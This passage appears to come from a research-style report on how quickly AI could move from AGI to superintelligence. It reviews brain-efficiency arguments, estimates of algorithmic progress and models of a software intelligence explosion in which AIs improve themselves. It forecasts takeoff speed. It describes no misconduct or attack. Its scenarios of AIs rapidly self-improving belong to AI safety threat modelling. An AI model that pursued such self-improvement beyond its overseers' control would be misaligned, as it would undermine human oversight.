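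If this were literally true, one H100 running at 40% of its peak could train a human-level mind in about eleven hours. That is hard to believe, and Forethought accepts that the brain may follow a completely different rule from language models. The calculation also estimates how much less compute is needed to reach the same ability, but Forethought treats the result as a gain in ability from the same compute, and the two may not be equal. The other six rows alone still multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude, so the estimate doesn't depend entirely on this one.

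Past progress is little help in judging such large numbers, because the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 over seven years is a little under three orders of magnitude. The gap of two to six orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain is much better supported than the rest, because brains already achieve that efficiency. On Greenblatt's conversion, a gain in the middle of that range would be enough to take AIs that already match top researchers to strong superintelligence. An average AGI would need more than six orders of magnitude.

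### Byrnes: a brain-like AI would need very few chips

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* draws a much bolder conclusion from the brain. Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that the brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, that someone will eventually discover it or something like it, and that this algorithm will need astonishingly little compute. He doesn't expect language models to lead to superintelligence.

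Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and computers, none of which were part of the life it evolved for. Byrnes concludes that the cortex uses a general method of learning, and that an AI with such a method could learn industrial design or how to use a new kind of robot by itself, as people do.

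He guesses that about one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind and run it at human speed. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, so training this AI would take about 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. If he is right, a company with 7 million H100e could run at least 7 million such AIs.

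Byrnes expects the step from there to superintelligence to be small. Once the new method does anything that looks like AGI, he thinks that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will remain, and between zero and two years on the calendar. AI 2027's scenario has AIs doing millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. He gives two reasons for the difference:

- Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives them a quick start and a natural ceiling. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. Whatever might stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it from learning to speak or do useful work in the first place.
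- Once developers had such an AI, they could easily improve on the human version. They could give it more neurons, more speed and more curiosity, and could merge what many copies had learned. He imagines a million fast, enlarged copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who can read each other's thoughts.

Critics accept that AI could become far more capable than the human brain but doubt that the jump will be so abrupt. They expect researchers to find worse versions of the algorithm before the complete one. The first useful version might need a thousand times as much training compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would run it on the huge clusters they had built for language models. They would probably also combine it with language models, gradually improving existing AIs. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip,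 someone would have used a large cluster to train an AI that automated much of AI research. Language models also have a simple core that could be explained in thirty pages, yet they took years of work to reach their current abilities.

Evolution gives the critics some support. Each of its small steps has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separately useful parts. One answer is that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece. Byrnes himself replies that there will be intermediate stages, but they will be less impressive than existing language models, so hardly anyone will notice them.

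The critics seem right about the intermediate stages, since AI companies have good reason to use a half-finished algorithm as soon as it helps. But their objection applies to the speed Byrnes predicts, not to his view of the hardware. A method a thousand times less efficient than human learning would need about 10²⁷ FLOP for training, roughly what OpenAI has already used to train a single model, so existing clusters could handle both the inefficient early version and the efficient later one.

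His view that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a programming environment, has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results make it less likely that AGI requires a brain-like method, but they are little evidence on whether a much more efficient method exists.

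### Cannell: the brain is already close to the limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both brains and AI hardware, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues against the idea that an AGI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within days. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar neural circuits in several separate lineages. AI researchers then rediscovered the same solution, a large neural network that learns from a great deal of data. He argues that if a radically better design existed, it would have to be very rare and hard to find.

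He compares this with video games. Programmers soon got everything they could out of each new console, and no engineer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on an old Atari. He thinks chips also limit how intelligent the software running on them can be, and that developers will reach that limit quickly.

Cannell supports this with a longer argument about hardware in *Brain Efficiency*, which starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit. After allowing for reliable signals, the wiring between neurons and the precision of synapses, he concludes that the brain's 10 watts are within about a factor of ten of the minimum. If so, better hardware could not make an AI much more efficient than a brain.

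Physicists have disputed this. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, objects that Cannell treats engineering difficulties as laws of physics. Cannell estimates that one synapse-like multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but the thermodynamic minimum for doing it digitally is under 0.32. Sending a bit from one place to another has no minimum energy requirement. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes adds that chips send signals at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much, although less than one millivolt would carry the information. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so in theory the wires could waste about a million times less energy, though he admits that nobody may ever manufacture such a chip.

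The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a participant asked how a neuron could be close to the limit when it moves thousands of ions and molecules to transmit one spike. Cannell answered that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit. He has also said that his limit applies only to conventional computers, the kind that people know how to build.

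With that restriction, Cannell may well be right about the energy. But this has little bearing on the months after AGI, when the chips are fixed and only the software changes. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves software aside. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". That argument consists mainly of the point about evolution and his record of predicting that larger neural networks would succeed.

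Readers of Cannell's post raised two objections to that part. One said that Einstein did far more for physics than an average person does, though his brain used no more energy, and that if differences that small matter so much, software could go further in the same direction. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates the gap, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and that human ability levels off near the top. Another reader argued that Cannell's reasoning would also have ruled out humans, since chimpanzee brains came from the same long evolutionary search, and yet a modest change led to a species that dominates the planet. Cannell answered that without culture, people are not much smarter than apes, and that language was a transition that can happen only once.

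His answer about culture is serious, since a person raised without language would not invent much. But the brain also evolved under restrictions that AI developers don't have. It had to run on 10 watts, fit through the birth canal and learn enough to survive within a few years. Algorithms have also been improving threefold or more each year, which would be unlikely if they were close to their ceiling, although some of that improvement may depend on growing hardware.

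Cannell's own figures make it hard to argue that existing hardware is insufficient. He estimates that a single 2021 graphics chip had enough computing power to run a brain-sized circuit but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips together would have the memory, and could run a thousand copies of the circuit at once. At that rate, 7 million H100e could run about 7 million human-level minds.

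His upper limit on the speed of self-improvement is also higher now. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million suitable chips in the world and estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with 7 million H100e could now do even the largest of these training runs in about five hours, if it could spread the run over all its chips. He assumed that each further level of ability would take ten times as much compute, so the next level would take about two days and the one after it three weeks.

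His remaining argument is that the minds could get only so much better than human. He thinks there may be a few orders of magnitude of software improvement to find, but that developers will have to use up much of it to reach AGI. Suppose only two orders of magnitude are left after that. At Greenblatt's rates, the 600,000 copies of the AGI would become about 5 million, each 1.6 times as fast and 2.4 standard deviations better, which would move an average member of a profession into the top 1%. Five million such workers would probably outdo 30,000 experts at law and most engineering. They might still do worse in mathematics or theoretical physics, where a few exceptional people make much of the progress.

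So even on a pessimistic view of algorithms, existing chips come fairly close to the standard. Argument (a) needs a stronger claim, such as that the brain computes far more than its synapses suggest, and there is little evidence for that. Even *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, which argues that the delay could be long, accepts that current compute seems enough once somebody has the right method.

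## How much algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware

Even if existing chips could run a strong superintelligence, someone would still have to find the algorithms for it. The best guide to how long that would take is how fast algorithms have improved so far. But they improved while companies were making their largest training runs about four times bigger every year, and some algorithms work better in bigger runs. If growing hardware caused much of the progress, algorithms would improve more slowly once the hardware stopped growing.

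### How fast algorithms have improved

Suppose a company needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to train a model that passes a certain exam, and only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later to train one that did equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is five. Another fivefold gain the next year would make the gain over two years 25.

Researchers can apply this definition directly by choosing a level of ability, listing the models that have reached it and plotting how much compute each one took to train. But few models sit at any given level, and companies often keep their training compute secret. In a February 2026 survey of the evidence, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an example of how such comparisons can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, algorithms would become 5¹²,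 or about 244 million, times more efficient.

The other method is to fit a statistical model to data on many AIs and credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. Ho and his colleagues did this in 2024 for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain was 22,000 times. Forethought's work on the software intelligence explosion relied on this estimate.

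Newer estimates are mostly higher. The table shows 2025 estimates from Parker Whitfill and colleagues, Aaron Scher, and Ho's team, along with Ho's best guess from 2026.

| Estimate | Training covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
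| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

Ho's team also tried two other methods in 2025, which gave estimates of 10 and 20 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 times a year based on the falling prices of open models.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's guess of 10 includes post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Most of the other estimates include little of the gain from post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it.

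The statistics are also unreliable. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, and this matters more here. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute already used to train the teacher. A company can use distillation to make a version of its best model that needs less compute, but not to make a model better than any it has.

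### The same algorithms at different sizes

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where such large gains come from. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same web text. Some were transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all large language models now use, and others were LSTMs, the leading design before that. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones, while a transformer can use every earlier word directly.

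They began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. A newer way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range saved the most, cutting compute by a factor of 1.87. A better way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut it by a factor of 1.17.

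These gains did not multiply. Going back to the older version of four components at once should have cost a factor of 3.55, but it cost only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did, because its other parts expect a modern engine, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. (A different way of reading the same training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.)

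The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered far more, and the gain grew with the size of the training run. The modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves and estimated a gain of about 91-fold for the largest runs of 2017. The gain from older to newer transformers was nearly the same at every size.

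They found one other improvement of this kind. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it two years later, showing that the model and the text should grow equally fast. The two rules give similar results in medium-sized runs, but their results diverge as runs get larger. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his team derived it from models that were too small.

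### From 21,400 to 155

Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied together the gains for the growing training runs of 2017 to 2025. Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a factor of 846, and correcting Kaplan's rule gave almost 10. Everything else they looked at gave about 2.6. The product is about 21,400.

Forethought compares this with the gain if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is only 155. The doubling times follow from counting how many doublings fit into each total and dividing the 96 months between 2017 and 2025 by that number:

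| | Growing compute | Constant 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 155× |
| Number of doublings | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Months per doubling | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| Gain per year | 3.5× | 1.9× |

So algorithms improved about half as fast at constant compute. (The paper's own text gives a total of only 20 for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but this is hard to reconcile with the gain of 26 that it reports for smaller runs.)

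Even the factor of 155 may overstate the pace of progress, because most of it comes from the transformer, which arrived at the start of the period. Kaplan's rule makes little difference in such small runs, so without the transformer the remaining factor is about 2.6 in eight years, or one doubling every six years. If there were no other gains, algorithms on fixed hardware would hardly improve.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 21,400. It requires extending the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the paper, and their estimate for 2012 to 2023 has fallen from 6,930 to 3,360. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller lowers the revised estimate to 485, and making it 25% larger raises the estimate to 35,860.

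Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving in GPT-2's training time since 2019, which amounts to a doubling about every nine months. That is also hard to reconcile with one doubling every six years. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the saving came from switching to that architecture. It took roughly 10²¹ FLOP to train, so the savings came in runs that were small to begin with and kept getting smaller. Part of the saved time may come from programs that keep the chips busier, but a company with fixed hardware would benefit from that too.

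The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain progress among leading language models since 2020, because nearly all of them have been transformers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge and took about the same compute to train. From this, Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Although OpenAI may have trained the newer model partly on text written by larger ones, the comparison holds training compute roughly constant.

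### Better data

Much of the missing progress probably came from better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues held constant in all their runs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data was the main source of improvement. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now heavily filter and rewrite their data and add AI-written text meant to teach particular skills. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data.

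*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that tried to separate the gains from better model design from the gains from better training data. It compared the effect of moving from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of moving from GPT-2's training text to a modern collection. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion tokens in all. The modern collection draws on the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text that improves models most. On what the post calls a naive reading of the result, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, and work on model design mattered much less.

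If data matters this much, argument (b) is weaker. Ho notes that AI models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. A large workforce of AIs could write exercises, solutions and automatic graders for training a new model, without waiting for a larger computer.

However, according to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering training data helps in small runs but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some gains that look independent of hardware in small experiments may therefore disappear in large training runs.

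### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much some newer algorithms depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each word. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, which grow with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If the true gain in large runs is 7-fold, the total gain rises from 21,400-fold to about 75,000-fold, and even more of it depends on growing hardware.

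MIT FutureTech, Gundlach's research group, posted a summary on LessWrong, and a reader explained why other comparisons find smaller gains. A model that uses 1/32 of its network for each word can cut compute by a factor of six, but only if it is trained on six times as much text for each parameter it uses. Researchers who don't adjust the amount of text miss much of the gain.

Nobody has published a similar measurement for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Forethought thinks this technique probably produced the largest single improvement in AI ability of the last few years and probably works better at larger scale. Training has nothing to strengthen until the model succeeds, so if it solves only one problem in a million, almost every attempt is wasted. Small models also stop improving much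 earlier than large ones.

Millidge also attributes the recent success of reinforcement learning to pretrained models having become good enough to earn some reward. But a model can reach that level of ability through better data as well as more compute. An AGI would be far above it on most tasks, so reinforcement learning could keep improving the AGI on fixed hardware even if it would have been useless on GPT-2. It might still fail on problems that the AGI almost never solves, which are the ones that separate an AGI from a strong superintelligence.

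### A model in which algorithms have to wait for chips

Forecasters usually assume that a model's capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Improving either one tenfold then has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's results rule this formula out, and offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. The units are arbitrary.

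| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Usual formula | Extreme formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the first two rows, better algorithms help as much as they do in the usual formula. In the third row, the algorithms are another ten times better, but capability stays the same because the training run is too small to benefit. Capability rises again only when compute grows, and quadrupling compute then makes it 16 times higher. If AI worked like this, a company with 600,000 AI researchers might spend a year developing much better algorithms and then have to wait for more chips before it could use them.

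We can't tell from the formula how close AI companies are to the point where better algorithms stop helping. AGI might arrive while A is still far below T, in which case algorithms could improve a lot before the limit mattered.

T can also grow while the hardware stays fixed, because it measures the compute in one training run. The expanded Colossus 2 could fit a run nine times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, which would raise the ceiling on capability 81-fold even under the extreme formula. A company could make this gain only once.

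### Did companies find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for Gundlach's results. Companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in large runs and had little reason to look for the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If their hardware stopped growing, they would direct their research differently, and so would AIs tasked with improving themselves on fixed hardware.

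Ho is more doubtful. He thinks algorithms that bring large gains without more compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. He has a point. AI companies haven't completely ignored small runs, since they want small models that are cheap to run, and university researchers have always had to work with little compute. On the other hand, the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 suggests work on small runs has been quite successful.

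DeepSeek-V3 is an example of progress with limited chips. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips, so it used H800s, a weaker version of the H100. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million hours, on better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was then one of the leading open models. DeepSeek saved compute by using a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic, and a form of attention that needs less memory.

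Josephson doesn't think this example supports the case for a software intelligence explosion, because DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at large scale. His team also took three improvements that work at any scale, tested them on a small copy of GPT-2, and found a combined gain of only 3.5x. He estimates that scale-dependent algorithms account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. But DeepSeek did have a large computer, though smaller than it wanted. An AI company in the months after AGI would also have less computing power than it wanted, but far more than DeepSeek had. The comparison with Meta exaggerates DeepSeek's achievement, since Llama 3.1 did not use a mixture of experts and much of the saving may come from that one technique.

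Larger computers may also have made improvements available that nobody has found yet. Nobody could have discovered the full value of transformers with the computers of 1995. Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms discoverable, and that the set at 10²⁷ FLOP may be larger than the earlier ones. Good algorithms might also be easier to notice at that scale. By 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so researchers could hardly have missed it.

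Readers of MIT FutureTech's summary drew opposite conclusions for this reason. One thought the results made a software intelligence explosion unlikely, or at least slow, because so few improvements had helped much without more hardware. Another replied that if two discoveries had produced 91% of the gain, nobody could know what a third would do. Two discoveries are too few to establish a rate of progress on fixed hardware, which could stall for a long time or jump suddenly.

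### Fixed hardware at today's scale

The figure of 155 describes very small training runs. A single H100 can do 10¹⁸ FLOP in less than an hour, and GPT-6 Astra's run was almost a billion times larger. If hardware stopped growing after AGI, companies could still do runs at least as large as Astra's, so any new scale-dependent algorithm would bring the gain it has in enormous runs as soon as a company used it.

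Without growing hardware, the algorithms that companies already use would stop becoming more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. These models seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. If a measured gain of 3 times a year included this 63%, new discoveries would account for only about 1.8 times a year.

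This is close to Forethought's result that algorithms improve about half as fast at constant compute. Halving the newer estimates is probably too pessimistic, since they mostly compare transformers with one another, but mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning may inflate them in a similar way. The table shows how long large gains would take at the speed of past research, with and without this correction:

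| Past rate of progress | Thousand-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 10× a year, at half speed | 6 years | 12 years |
| 3× a year | 6 years | 13 years |
| 3× a year, at half speed | 13 years | 25 years |

These figures assume improvements don't become harder to find, and they don't account for the growing compute that past researchers had for their experiments. By Greenblatt's conversion, a thousand-fold gain would probably be enough to turn AIs that match the best human researchers into a strong superintelligence. To achieve that gain within a year, AIs would have to improve algorithms 3 to 13 times as fast as people have.

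## The feedback loop when AI does the research

A company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could probably improve its algorithms several times as fast as people have. Some forecasters expect the pace to keep rising, because better algorithms would give the company more and better AI researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop. As AI systems become better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds still better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

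But good ideas get harder to find. AI companies have already made some of the easiest gains by removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting Kaplan's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that nobody can find the same idea twice, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

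### Two imaginary companies

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's first report on the software intelligence explosion, illustrate this with a simple example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings take:

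| | Papers for each doubling | AI researchers | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the first row, the workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second row, the work grows by only 50% each time, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If this continued, all the doublings together would take eight months and leave the company with infinitely many AI researchers, which is impossible, so something would stop the trend before then.

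Forecasters describe the difference using the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Over many doublings, r is about 0.6 for the company that slows down and 1.7 for the one that speeds up. If r is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes equally long.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software, it is:

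growth rate of S = constant × L^λ ÷ S^β

Here S is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of S slows the same workforce's progress by 16%.

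While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AIs do all of it, L is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which is proportional to S. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the faster improvement raises the growth rate further. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as software improves. The dividing line is r = 1 because r is the ratio λ/β.

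Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this equation really describes a labour explosion, since S measures how much work the chips can do. AIs could also use their research to become more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mixture of more work and more intelligence, so he regards the equation as something of a lower bound.

The equation can also be used to estimate r from past growth. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubled every year and efficiency quadrupled, r would be 2.

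### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields. Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates. For image recognition, it measured effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
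| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

The last figure compares a typical improvement in algorithms of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They give most weight to the estimate for image recognition, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best evidence is compatible with progress that fades.

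They then raise the estimate because improvements made after pretraining multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and because new abilities make AIs more useful than efficiency figures show. Each effect could raise r by up to about a factor of two, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. A newer estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, is in the same range. Tadepalli reports it as 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

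But computing power was growing throughout, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

They also expect r to fall over time, because it must reach zero when software cannot improve any further. The sooner full automation arrives, the less r will have fallen. An early AGI would have less hardware but more easy improvements left to find.

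### The first speed-up

In Forethought's second paper on the subject, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would happen after full automation. They assume that 30 equally capable AIs could replace each human researcher and that each AI would think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour.

Having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make progress about 15 times as fast rather than 900 times, because the AIs would duplicate work and have to share the same chips for experiments. In the simulation, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so multiplying either by 100 has the same effect as multiplying both by 10. With compute fixed, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work (λ is 0.6).

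Other methods give similar answers. In a survey of five AI researchers, the estimates of the overall effect imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of 10, and the separate estimates for each cause imply a factor of 28. A calculation based on AI 2027's interviews gives a factor of 21.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because less capable AIs would already have been helping with research before full automation and would have found many of the easy improvements. That seems right, but it also means that part of the speed-up would come before full automation.

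### How r comes out at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden begin with the estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Greater ability is worth more than extra copies (×2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing, so no new scale opens up (×9/16) | 1.7 |
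| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

They use 1.2 as the median and allow anything from 0.4 to 3.6.

The reduction for training runs of a fixed size comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, looking at one fixed level of ability, estimated that it doubled every 16 months. The difference between these rates agrees well with the later finding that language-model algorithms improved about half as fast at constant compute.

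The factor of two for greater ability is less certain. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled whenever an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. They assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two such doublings, because a company can use the saved compute to train a smarter model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would reduce the final r to almost exactly 1.

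In an appendix, they also estimate r without counting any gain in ability, and get 1 to 2. But that estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table, which together would cut it by 70%, to between 0.3 and 0.6. On these figures, an explosion on fixed hardware requires AIs to become smarter as well as more numerous.

### A worked example

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured in their way, has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to about 11 days. Each later doubling time depends on the one before it:

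next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of doublings in the pace of progress when the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. It is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers would therefore make progress 23% faster.

At r = 1.2 the exponent is −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. At r = 0.7 it is about 0.13, and each doubling takes 9% longer. The table ignores any limit on how good software can become:

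| r | Change in each doubling time | Time for 20 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 1.0 | none | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 20 months | 11.5 years |
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 44 years | 22,000 years |

Twenty doublings make software a million times better, meaning the improvement is as useful as having a million times as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency doubles only half as often, so it would double ten times in the same period, a gain of about a thousand-fold. A million-fold gain in training efficiency would take 40 doublings of software.

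Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference over 20 doublings. The initial speed-up can matter more. At r = 1.2, 20 doublings would take 22 months if full automation doubled the pace of progress, and six weeks if it multiplied the pace by 32. The value of r becomes decisive over a larger number of doublings, or when r is far below 1.

These changes are small because p is low. Eth and Davidson ignored duplicated work in their own illustration, which is the same as setting p to 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to a year of current AI progress, including the contribution of new hardware.

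### What the simulations found

In the full simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of algorithmic efficiency. The median distance to that limit is 11 years of AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so the limit is about 88 software doublings away. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after about 15 doublings, and progress slows from then on. The first 20 doublings still take about 6 months, but the first 40 take 15 months instead of 8.

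Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing p, r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit at random from their ranges. They found these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

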